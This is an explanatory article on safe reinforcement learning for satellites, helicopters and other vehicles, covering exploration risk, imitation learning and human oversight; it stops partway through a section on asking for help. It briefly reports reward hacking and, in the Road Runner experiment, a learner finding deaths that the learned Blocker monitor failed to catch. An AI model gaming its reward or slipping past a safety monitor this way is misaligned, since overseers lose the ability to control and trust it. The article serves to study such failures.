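# Safe reinforcement learning for aircraft, spacecraft and other systems that cannot afford a failure

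## How reinforcement learning differs from learning with labelled examples

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its own settings so that better-scoring actions become more likely. Nobody has to know the right action in advance. This is the method's main attraction, since people can often recognise a good landing without being able to write down every command that produces one. The drawback is that the program must make bad attempts to learn that they are bad. A bad attempt at a board game loses only the game, but one on an aircraft or a spacecraft can destroy the vehicle. Safe reinforcement learning developed to address this danger.

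### The learning loop

InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite developed by the University of Würzburg and the Technische Universität Berlin, reached orbit in January 2025. It turns using three small reaction wheels. When a wheel accelerates one way, the satellite rotates the other. Normally, the satellite uses a conventional formula to calculate how hard to drive each wheel. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing that formula with a neural network trained on a simulated copy of the satellite.

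The control loop runs once a second. The network receives an observation of 39 numbers, which describe how far the satellite points from its target, how fast it is rotating, how fast the wheels are spinning and what the local magnetic field is. It outputs an action of three numbers between −1 and 1, one per wheel, which the software scales into torques. The wheels respond, the satellite turns, and the sensors supply a new observation. During training, each step also produces a reward, a single number that scores that step.

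The designers specify the behaviour they want through the reward formula. Its main term gives up to 1 for a step that brings the satellite nearer its target. It subtracts about 1 if the satellite is still drifting away but more slowly than before, and up to 2 if the drift is not slowing. Within about one degree of the target, the reward jumps to as much as 21 for a satellite that is motionless and exactly on target. Separate penalties cover rotation faster than 10 degrees per second and abrupt changes of command. Djebko and colleagues added the second penalty to prevent "reward hacking", the field's term for scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, in this case by slamming the wheels from one extreme to the other.

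Researchers formalise the loop as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five items: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition law $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The learner usually does not know $P$ and can only sample from it, one step at a time.

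Real controllers rarely receive the full state. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 203 application papers, treats the choice of what the policy receives and controls as the design decision specific to spacecraft. On the InnoCube satellite, a single snapshot would not show how the satellite is responding to its wheels, so the observation includes most readings from both the present second and the one before, together with the last command.

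The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. InnoCube's policy is a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, with later rewards counting for less, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots\right]$$

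Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first step, $r_1$ the reward for the second, and so on. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything random: the starting position, the disturbances along the way, and any randomness in the policy. The discount factor sets how far ahead the sum effectively reaches. The team trained the network for InnoCube's wheels with $\gamma = 0.95$, so a reward 14 seconds away counts for about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 100 seconds away for less than a hundredth. A short horizon suits wheels because a wrong command can spin the satellite up within seconds. An earlier version of the network also controlled magnetic coils, whose push is far weaker, and for these the team began with 0.97.

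A training algorithm runs the loop many times to estimate this average, and adjusts the network's weights to favour actions that brought more than the expected return. The last round of InnoCube's training alone used a billion steps, which would take about 32 years in orbit at one step per second.

### Three ways to learn one task

Suppose engineers have a lot of data for training a network to point a satellite. What the network can learn depends on what the data contain.

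In supervised learning, every example carries a label, which is the correct answer. For pointing, the examples are a large set of situations, each paired with the torque that an expert or a numerical solver would apply. Training shrinks the gap between the network's output and the label. In *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025) did this at the European Space Agency (ESA) for four guidance problems, including a transfer from Earth to Mars and a landing on the comet 67P. They started from one solved trajectory, generated hundreds of thousands of neighbouring optimal ones, and sampled each at 100 points. They then trained a small network of about 2,500 parameters to reproduce the thrust at every point, a method called behavioural cloning.

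Unsupervised learning searches unlabelled data for structure, such as which readings belong together and which fit nowhere. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, applied it to records from two ESA missions. For one mission, their method sorted the telemetry into clusters that match the satellite's recurring modes of operation, then flagged readings that lay far from any cluster or in a thinly populated region. It caught 62 per cent of the anomalies that experts had marked, and a different model caught 41 per cent in the other, steadier mission. Such methods can help operators notice that a satellite is behaving oddly, but they do not produce the commands needed to point it.

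A reinforcement learning system receives a score for its actions, but not the correct answer that a labelled example would provide. In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich compare this to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. Each reading shows how good the current spot is, but not where the best spot is or even which way to step next.

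A supervised learner works through examples that somebody else has gathered, whereas the walker has to choose where to stand. The walker can identify the best spot only by comparing it with others, so standing in some worse ones is unavoidable. Barto and Dietterich call this a logical necessity, and it also applies to wheel commands. Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. The simplest method, ε-greedy, takes the best action found so far most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε.

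A reinforcement learner generates its own training data. Its policy determines which situations it encounters, and its experience in them changes the policy. When a supervised learner gets a training example wrong, the mistake only changes a number in an error formula, whereas a reinforcement learner's mistake can turn a satellite the wrong way. This can cause damage if the satellite is real. InnoCube's operators limit rotation to 20 degrees per second about any axis, because faster spinning strains the antenna rods and weakens both radio contact and solar power. The first rounds of training had no such limit because the satellite was simulated and had no antenna to break.

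Copying an expert avoids the danger of exploration, but Barto and Dietterich use the example of a car to show how it can fail. A network trained to copy a good driver matches the driver's steering almost perfectly, but eventually makes a small error that puts the right-hand wheels over the edge of the road. The driver never did that, so the training data contain no example of what to do next, and the car may leave the road altogether. Even a network that is right in 99.99 per cent of the expert's situations can fail because of a single error, since every action helps to determine the next situation. They argue that a reinforcement learner does better because it crashes, receives a large negative reward, and learns to keep away from the edge. The argument is sound if the crashed car can be replaced.

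Holt and colleagues compared cloning with reinforcement learning on the same four problems. The cloned networks followed the optimal trajectories more closely, as long as they stayed within what the training set covered. The networks trained by reinforcement learning coped better with random disturbances, and sometimes found a better route than any in the demonstrations. Holt and colleagues point out that spaceflight favours cloning more than drone racing does, because space is comparatively calm and well modelled. Cloning looks attractive mainly where a solver can supply good labels for all the states the vehicle is likely to reach.

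### Two meanings of "supervision"

The terms can be confusing because engineers also use "supervised" in its everyday sense of somebody keeping watch. Alcarria and colleagues call their method unsupervised, meaning that its training data had no labels. Djebko and colleagues use the same word for experiments that InnoCube carried out from a stored list of commands while no operator was directing it. Their earlier tests had relied on live commands from the ground, during radio passes of at most 12 minutes. In the "unsupervised" runs, a separate piece of software still monitored the satellite and could switch the network off.

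A learner can be supervised through labelled examples, by a person who watches and can intervene, in both ways or in neither. Behavioural cloning on an office computer uses only labels. A drone that learns from rewards while a safety pilot stands ready to take over has only the human watcher. A learner has both when a human teacher demonstrates the manoeuvre and also intervenes when it goes wrong. A reinforcement learner that runs overnight in a simulator has neither.

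Adding a safety monitor does not turn reinforcement learning into supervised learning. A pilot who takes over the controls may save the aircraft, but the learning algorithm receives the correct action only if someone records the pilot's commands and feeds them back as labels. Labels also do not stop a bad command from reaching the motors.

### Training, deployment and the meaning of "safe"

InnoCube's network did all of its trial-and-error learning on the ground. The satellite received a file of about 105 kilobytes containing the finished weights, and its onboard processor took about 38 milliseconds to turn an observation into a command. The network did not learn in orbit, so it was a frozen policy, meaning one whose parameters no longer change once it is in use.

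In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe the current approach for spacecraft as training a network through thousands to millions of simulated runs on a powerful computer. The resulting network is small and typically deterministic, so it gives the same output whenever the observation is the same. They expect the next step to be continued training on the ground with periodic updates to the vehicle. They expect learning on board only later, if at all, because when a network changes in orbit there is little opportunity to test each change before it takes effect.

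Freezing the policy ends exploration and the random commands that come with it, but it does not make the policy right. A frozen network will produce a command for any observation, even one unlike anything in its training, and Djebko and colleagues warn that neural networks tend to do well between the cases they were trained on and badly beyond them. InnoCube's wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after they were switched on, which the simulator had not modelled. The network coped, although the formula for expected return did not guarantee that it would.

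A learned controller can therefore do harm both during training and after deployment, and definitions of the field have come to cover both periods. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Kushwaha and colleagues say the constraints should hold in both training and deployment. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, argue for safety during training because failures then break expensive hardware. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects robots that learn quickly through repeated crashes, however good the final policy.

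The 2015 survey also sorted existing methods into two broad families. Methods in the first change the objective, because an average can hide a disastrous outcome. García and Fernández reproduce an example with two policies. Leaving aside a small term common to both, the first averages 311 points and the second 310, so ordinary reinforcement learning would favour the first. But the first policy's worst outcome is 44 points, while the second scores 310 every time, so maximising the worst-case return would favour the second. Other methods in this family subtract a measure of risk from the return, or maximise the return subject to a limit on some other quantity.

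The second family of methods keeps the objective the same and changes how the learner explores. According to the survey, most standard exploration rules ignore risk. When ε-greedy picks an action at random, for example, it is as likely to pick any given ruinous action as a harmless one. Methods in this family either bring in outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or use an estimate of each action's danger to guide the choice. The families overlap, because a learner with a different objective will also explore differently.

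This division of the field is now out of date. Kushwaha and colleagues report that limits on expected cost have become the prevalent way to state the problem. The division also leaves a gap that matters for flight, because both families act on how a policy learns and neither helps much once the policy is fixed and running on board. By 2021, Brunke and colleagues treated methods that certify a learned controller or filter its commands, however it was trained, as a separate category.

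## Why one failure can be unacceptable

Most controller failures are temporary. If a satellite points the wrong way for an hour, it loses an hour of work, and then its operators turn it back. Nobody can undo a catastrophic failure, such as the loss of the vehicle or of a life, and no later success makes up for it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a crashed robotic vehicle, a serious medical error and larger disasters.

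### What a lost vehicle costs

Spacecraft are among the most expensive machines. Even an ordinary geosynchronous communications satellite, which circles the Earth once a day, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*. The James Webb Space Telescope cost more than ten billion dollars.

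Money cannot make up for the loss of a system that has no replacement. There is only one Webb telescope, and it is about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no repair crew has ever travelled. Satellites closer to Earth are also hard to repair, although robotic servicing has begun. The commercial Mission Extension Vehicle, for example, docks with ageing communications satellites to prolong their lives.

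The damage may also reach people who never agreed to the risk, even if the system's owner did. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a failure in orbit can interrupt communications, navigation and Earth observation, and that a collision creates debris whose effects can spread to other orbits. An aircraft that fails over a town can kill people on the ground.

### When crashing is affordable

In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) deliberately crashed a small hobby drone to teach it to fly indoors using only its camera. Human pilots avoid walls, so their flights contain almost no examples of what to avoid. The drone instead took off, flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, returned to its starting point and picked another direction. In 40 hours of flying across 20 indoor environments, it collided about 11,500 times, or once every 12 or 13 seconds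 on average.

An accelerometer registered each impact, and the software labelled images from early in that flight as safe to fly towards and those from just before the impact as unsafe. A network learned to tell the two apart. To steer, the drone compared the network's outputs for the whole camera view and for crops of its left and right sides. Strictly, this is supervised learning with automatic labels, though the data came from trial and error.

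The results were good for 2017. In all six test environments, two of which had also supplied training data, the drone flew farther before a collision than a rival system that estimated depth from the camera image. Near a glass door, where depth estimates are unreliable, the drone averaged 28 metres and the rival system 3. Human pilots who saw only the camera image did better than the drone in four of the environments, but in a narrow hallway they averaged 96 metres and the drone 115.

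Gandhi and colleagues call the cost of catastrophic failure "negligible" in their set-up because the drone's protective hulls were cheap and easy to replace. The drone's collisions were therefore not catastrophic by the definition used here. Crashing was a sensible way to learn, and it gave the team real images of cluttered rooms, which they thought simulators of the time reproduced poorly.

Learning by crashing stops being an option when the crashes it requires would cost more than the budget. It stops being an option sooner if a crash can hurt a bystander or if nobody can return the vehicle to its starting point. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) notes that operators can usually reset drones and driving robots, at least during training, and its method requires at least one such reset. A satellite cannot get back the fuel it has burned. Practising on a cheap copy helps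 only to the extent that the copy behaves like the original.

In *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, Rastgoftar (2026) warns that exploratory actions can put a hypersonic vehicle into states from which it cannot recover. The simulated vehicle's engine produces no thrust below Mach 4, so if a manoeuvre slows the vehicle below that speed, the engine cannot speed it up again. Flying too fast is also dangerous, because heating in the model rises with the cube of speed. At the same altitude, flying 10 per cent faster increases heating by 33 per cent.

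Moving the trial and error into a simulator prevents such losses during training, but the policy can still fail in deployment. In May 2025, a policy that Chapin and colleagues had trained in simulation failed its first attempt to dock a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. The robot's ordinary controller took over and held it steady. The team could not establish the cause but suspects an error in the robot's estimate of its own position. Data from a crash in training may prevent the next one, but if the only vehicle crashes in deployment, the data can help only a later mission.

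### How small risks add up

Suppose that each trial carries a 1 per cent chance of destroying the vehicle. It survives one trial with probability 0.99, two with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and so on. After 100 trials the chance that the vehicle still exists is about 37 per cent, and after 1,000 it is about 0.004 per cent. For a crash chance $p$ per trial, the chance of surviving $n$ trials is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

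where the approximation holds for small $p$. Making each trial ten times safer therefore buys about ten times as many trials at the same overall risk.

| Chance of a crash per trial | Survives 100 trials | Survives 1,000 trials | Survives 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

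Reinforcement learning can need far more trials than the table covers. InnoCube's last training round took a billion steps. If a real satellite took that many, with a one-in-a-billion chance of destruction at each step, it would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving.

A learner should become safer with practice, so the risk at each step need not stay constant. Plaut, Zhu and Russell allow for this by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, given that none has happened so far. The product is the overall chance of survival, whether or not the steps are independent.

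A learner whose risk falls steadily may still be unlikely to survive. For example, if its chance of crashing is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on, its average risk per step falls towards zero and is only about 0.65 per cent over 1,000 steps. Yet its chance of surviving all 1,000 steps is 1 in 1,001. If the risks fell faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival would never drop below one half.

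In learning theory, the standard measure of a learner is regret, the gap between what it achieves and what a reference policy would have achieved. A learner usually passes if its average regret per step shrinks to zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell observe that this permits any number of serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Their stricter goal is for the gap between the learner's overall chance of survival and a human mentor's to shrink to zero.

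### Why a high average return can include a crash

Since a crash ends all later reward, ordinary training might seem to discourage it sufficiently. Whether it does depends on how much the later reward is worth. Suppose a cautious policy earns 1 point per step for ever. A fast policy earns 1.25 points per step, but at the end of each step it has a 1 per cent chance of a crash, after which it earns nothing. With the discount factor that the InnoCube team used, 0.95, the expected returns are

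$$J_{\text{cautious}}=\frac{1}{1-0.95}=20, \qquad J_{\text{fast}}=\frac{1.25}{1-0.95\times 0.99}\approx 21.$$

Training would favour the fast policy, although it has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 steps, because the discount factor makes rewards that far ahead almost worthless. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cautious policy scores 100 and the fast one about 63. At 0.95, a penalty of more than 6 points for a crash would also put the cautious policy ahead. But the designers would then have to value the vehicle in the same points as a slightly faster turn, and a learner without a model discovers the penalty only by crashing.

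An expected return is an average over many possible runs. A simulator can produce those runs because it restarts with a new vehicle after every crash, but the owner of one satellite gets only one run.

Some theoretical guarantees do not account for crashes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examine a common standard that compares a learner with the best possible behaviour from its current state. A learner that has fallen into a trap, meaning a state it cannot leave and where rewards stay low, counts as optimal under this standard because even the best possible behaviour from there would do just as badly.

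### Two worlds that look the same

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a short proof that a learner with no prior knowledge cannot find out which actions are fatal without trying them. The proof uses two possible worlds, each with two actions, a and b. In one world, action a earns a point every time, while action b leads to a trap where the reward is zero forever. In the other, the effects of a and b are swapped.

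Before the first action, the learner's observations are identical in both worlds, so it must choose a with the same probability $q$ in both. It enters the trap at once with probability $1-q$ in the world where b is fatal, and with probability $q$ in the world where a is fatal. These probabilities add up to 1, so the risk is at least 50 per cent in at least one of the worlds. A better algorithm cannot change this, because it has nothing to learn from yet. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem: an untried action might bring high reward for ever or lasting ruin, so the learner risks a large loss whether or not it tries the action.

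*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can abstain when in doubt. Abstaining is always safe and earns zero, while committing to an existing policy can cause arbitrarily large losses. But abstaining gives no information about what committing would have done, so a learner that always abstains learns nothing. If every situation is far from anything familiar, committing might earn a point each time or cause an enormous loss, and the learner can find out which only by committing. A vehicle in flight may not even have the option to abstain, since an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air.

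Cohen and colleagues show that an agent that must eventually behave optimally in any environment a computer could describe has to keep trying everything. If no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning no longer able to bring about its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues blame the field's habit of assuming that every state can be reached from every other, so that no mistake is permanent. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) had already objected that most physical systems would break before a learner had explored them reasonably well.

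These proofs show that safety during learning has to come from prior knowledge of the system and cannot come from the learning algorithm alone. They apply to learners that start without such knowledge, and an engineer could fairly object that nobody flies one. A team that builds a satellite, for example, already knows its mass, the torque its reaction wheels can produce and the laws of motion.

### Safe exploration as a problem in AI safety

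*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, made safe exploration one of its main topics. Exploring in an Atari game can at worst lose points, but a robot helicopter can crash. Exploration rules that choose actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically ignore such dangers. More sophisticated rules, which follow one exploratory plan for a long time, might do more harm than random actions.

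*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also explains why the problem should be solvable. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. Engineers often build such knowledge in by hand. For example, they might program a helicopter to climb whenever it comes too close to the ground, overriding the learned policy. According to the paper, this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For a system that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, the list of possible disasters may be too long to write.

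The agenda describes six more general approaches. A designer can train for the worst case instead of the average, start from expert demonstrations, or do most of the exploring in simulation. The learner can explore freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable, such as well above the ground. A trusted policy can limit the learner to actions from which that policy could recover, so a dive is acceptable as long as there is still time to pull out. Finally, a person can check risky actions, although there may be too many to check or too little time.

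*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) distinguishes safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general, which may require only the final policy to be safe. In safe exploration, every policy used during learning must be safe. The learner also cannot avoid a violation by stopping just before it, because a run must continue to the end of the task once it has started.

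### What can break the deadlock

The first kind of help is a model of the vehicle. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls safety "generally ill-posed" without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the unknown dynamics. The paper assumes a model with a known limit on its error. In Kosoy's example, a model helps only if its error is small enough to rule out one of the two worlds.

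Learning can also start from a known safe policy. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) begin with a cautious policy obtained from a simulator or recorded data, and let the learner experiment only while it can still fall back on that policy within its safety budget. They accept poor performance during learning but require every episode to satisfy the safety constraint. Their guarantee holds only with high probability. It also assumes that the real vehicle's dynamics fall within the range the team considers plausible, and that the cautious policy satisfies the constraint throughout that range.

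Inferring from one safe action that others are safe requires a further assumption. One option is to assume smoothness, which limits how quickly conditions change from one place to the next. If a rover measures a slope of 10 degrees, and the slope can change by at most 2 degrees per metre, then all ground within 5 metres is no steeper than 20 degrees. If the rover can safely handle that slope, it can drive there, measure again and extend the safe area.

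*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested a statistical version of this idea on a simulated Mars rover near a crater that it could enter but not leave. The rover explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater, while random exploration eventually attempted an unsafe move. The rover also avoided some safe ground near the rim because it had too little data. Assuming smoothness is harder to justify where conditions change abruptly, as when a wing stalls or two spacecraft touch. The assumption also becomes less useful as the number of measurements describing the situation grows. The bound that Liaw and Plaut prove on their learner's losses worsens exponentially with that number.

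A helper who knows which action is fatal can tell the learner. Kosoy proves guarantees for learners that ask for help, and so do Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues.

Researchers who make fewer assumptions generally have to accept some failures. VentureBeat reported on a method from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, that needs only a signal that a catastrophic failure has occurred. It trains a "safety critic" to overestimate the chance of failure, which keeps the actual chance below a set limit during training. The team tested the method in simulation, where a failure does no physical damage. On a spacecraft, such a limit is useful only if it is low enough for the one vehicle available.

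### The trust gap

Organisations face a deadlock much like the learner's. Operators do not trust autonomous systems that have had little testing, and they are reluctant to give test time to systems they do not trust. Hobbs and colleagues call this the "trust gap", a problem Hobbs had described with other co-authors in 2023. A robotics team on the ground can let a policy fail, correct the simulator and try again, but spacecraft teams have few chances to test in orbit and much more to lose each time.

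Conventional controllers suffer less from this, because engineers can analyse their equations and show in advance that they are correct. Chapin and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning does not yet allow the same level of formal verification. According to Hobbs and colleagues, methods for proving properties of neural networks still work only for small problems and short periods. Flight tests therefore have to supply more of the evidence, and they are short. Chapin's team had about seven minutes on the space station, enough for eight manoeuvres. A controller with a 1 per cent chance of failing each manoeuvre would complete eight in a row 92 per cent of the time, so engineers could learn little about rare failures even if all eight succeeded.

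One way to narrow the gap is to begin with tasks where a failure is likely to be recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues suggest this is partly why early experiments in space have concentrated on attitude control, or pointing a satellite. A satellite that points the wrong way may lose solar power or radio contact, but operators can usually manage those risks. Controlling where a spacecraft goes is more dangerous because a wrong command can cause a collision. Success at pointing gives operators some reason to allow the next test, but little direct evidence about docking.

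## Learning under a human teacher or safety pilot

A learner that starts with no knowledge cannot tell a fatal action from a useful one, but a person often can. People can pass on this knowledge by demonstrating the task, blocking dangerous actions as the learner tries them, or answering its requests for help. In flight tests of learned policies, a safety pilot usually sits in the cockpit, ready to take over at once.

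### Learning from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded commands, avoids exploration, but its errors compound. The cloned driver in Barto and Dietterich's example left the road after one small error, because it had no example of how to get back. Longer tasks make this much worse. Suppose that a cloned policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and that its first error takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that it stays lost for the rest of the run. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of steps it spends lost is

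$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right]\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

where the approximation holds while $\varepsilon T$ is small. If the policy is right 99.99 per cent of the time, it spends about 48 steps lost in a run of 1,000 and about 187 in a run of 2,000. A policy that recovered at once from each error would average 0.1 and 0.2 wrong steps. Doubling the run therefore doubles the errors of a policy that can recover, but nearly quadruples those of one that cannot.

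Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It collects the expert's labels in the situations that the learner gets itself into. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets out the procedure, which repeats three steps:

1. A mixture of the expert and the learner controls the vehicle: $\pi_t=\beta_t\pi^*+(1-\beta_t)\hat{\pi}_t$. Here $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, $\hat{\pi}_t$ is the learner's, and $\beta_t$ is the expert's share of control, which normally shrinks from round to round.
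2. The expert labels every situation that came up with the command they would have given.
3. The algorithm adds these examples to those from all earlier rounds and trains a new policy on the whole collection.

If the learner drifts towards the edge of the road, the expert labels that moment "steer back", so the next policy has an example to follow. Ross and his colleagues tested DAgger on a car-racing game, with labels from a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with labels from a near-optimal planner. It outperformed earlier approaches on both.

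A crash in either game does no harm, but the procedure is riskier on an aircraft because labels do not stop a bad command. Later variants address this by changing who holds the controls. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training robots in the real world, HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases the decision on how novel and how risky the situation looks.

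For *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues at Stanford University first had a human pilot fly a radio-controlled helicopter. These flights helped them find a dynamics model, which predicts how the helicopter moves after each command, and a reward function for the manoeuvres. They then used reinforcement learning with both to work out a controller. The helicopter became the first to complete four aerobatic manoeuvres by itself: a forward flip, a sideways roll, and two "funnels", which are fast sideways circles with either the nose or the tail pointing at the centre.

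By 2010, the helicopters could also fly "chaos", which many pilots consider the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, although the expert had demonstrated only flips on the spot (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010). Abbeel and his colleagues report that their controllers flew complete airshows, landed without engine power, and performed as well as the expert pilot or better.

A cloned policy would struggle to beat its teacher, since it is trained to reproduce the teacher's commands, including the mistakes. The Stanford controllers could do better because they optimised a reward. They also needed few dangerous experiments, since a competent person had already flown the helicopter through the difficult states and brought it back. But someone had to be able to fly the manoeuvre, or at least its parts. Demonstrations did not remove the need for a safety pilot either. Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2020), in *A General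 Framework to Increase Safety of Learning Algorithms for Dynamical Systems*, recall that early projects on learned helicopter control relied on a human pilot to take over when the controller failed.

### Blocking dangerous actions

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a learner could explore without causing a single catastrophe if a person checked every action. The person sees each action the learner proposes before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty instead of its reward. The computer records every situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.

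After a few hours, a classifier called the Blocker is trained by supervised learning to imitate the person's vetoes. The Blocker then replaces the person and checks the learner's actions. Because a missed catastrophe is far worse than a needless veto, the Blocker can at first reject anything even slightly suspicious. The team then relaxes it just enough for the learner to make progress.

The tests used three Atari games. Losing at Atari harms nobody, so the team defined one outcome in each game as the catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. The team chose outcomes that the overseer could prevent at the last moment without any skill at the game. Intervening at the last moment may not work in flight, because an aircraft may be beyond recovery several seconds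 before it hits the ground.

Two of the researchers oversaw every frame of the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game slowed down, and the Blocker then supervised another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. Learners with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell by a factor of 50. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) credits the method with training agents "without a single catastrophe", which is true of only two of the three games.

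The trouble in Road Runner arose because a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where scoring is easier than in the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner began running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. These deaths looked unlike those in the Blocker's training data, and the Blocker did not block them. The death rate rose almost to that of a learner with no oversight.

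Saunders and his colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames that had trained the Blocker and found mistakes in the labels. Twenty minutes of corrections, followed by retraining, cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. Any learned monitor is vulnerable to such mistakes, because a learner that explores for long enough is likely to find a gap that leads to a higher score.

The team also tried penalties without vetoes. These learners came to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing some. In Pong the cause seems to have been forgetting. Once a learner avoids the bottom of the screen, it no longer receives penalties for going there, and further training can overwrite what it learned. Even after a learner had mastered the game, the probability it gave to the forbidden action swung between one in a billion and three in ten. It attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 games while learning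 continued, 3 with learning switched off, and none with random choice switched off as well. This is some support for flying a frozen policy, although Pong is a very simple test.

Human time is the greater obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the hours of watching, $C$, as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong the three values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which multiply to about 4.4 hours.

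The ratio $\rho$ was low because an untrained learner made mistakes constantly. Once it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. A person would have to watch a learner that was this careful from the start for 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, the estimate is at least a year, because the dangerous ledges are spread over rooms that a learner may need 100 million frames to reach. A safer learner therefore takes longer to supervise, at least if the aim is to train a replacement for the supervisor. One proposed solution is a learner that seeks out catastrophes early, while the person is watching. On a real aircraft, that would rely on the person never missing one.

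More recent methods learn more from each takeover. According to *UniIntervene++*, HIL-SERL stores the person's corrections alongside both the demonstrations and the learner's own experience, while RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the person has to recognise trouble but need not respond to it perfectly. Both methods still generally depend on an operator to watch, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second learned agent and keeps the human as a last resort.

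### Asking for help

A person would not have to watch the learner if it could recognise situations it couldn't handle. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues worked out when it can be safe to let the learner decide when to ask for help. In their model, the learner can ask a mentor at any step, and the mentor shows what they would do. The learner never observes how dangerous an action was, so it learns about safety only from the mentor.

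The algorithm keeps a collection of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor so far. At each step it picks one of these policies, which proposes an action. Among the recorded situations in which the mentor chose that action, it then finds the one most similar to the current situation. If the match is close enough, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor shows it, and records the answer. It also asks at random from time to time to improve the weights.

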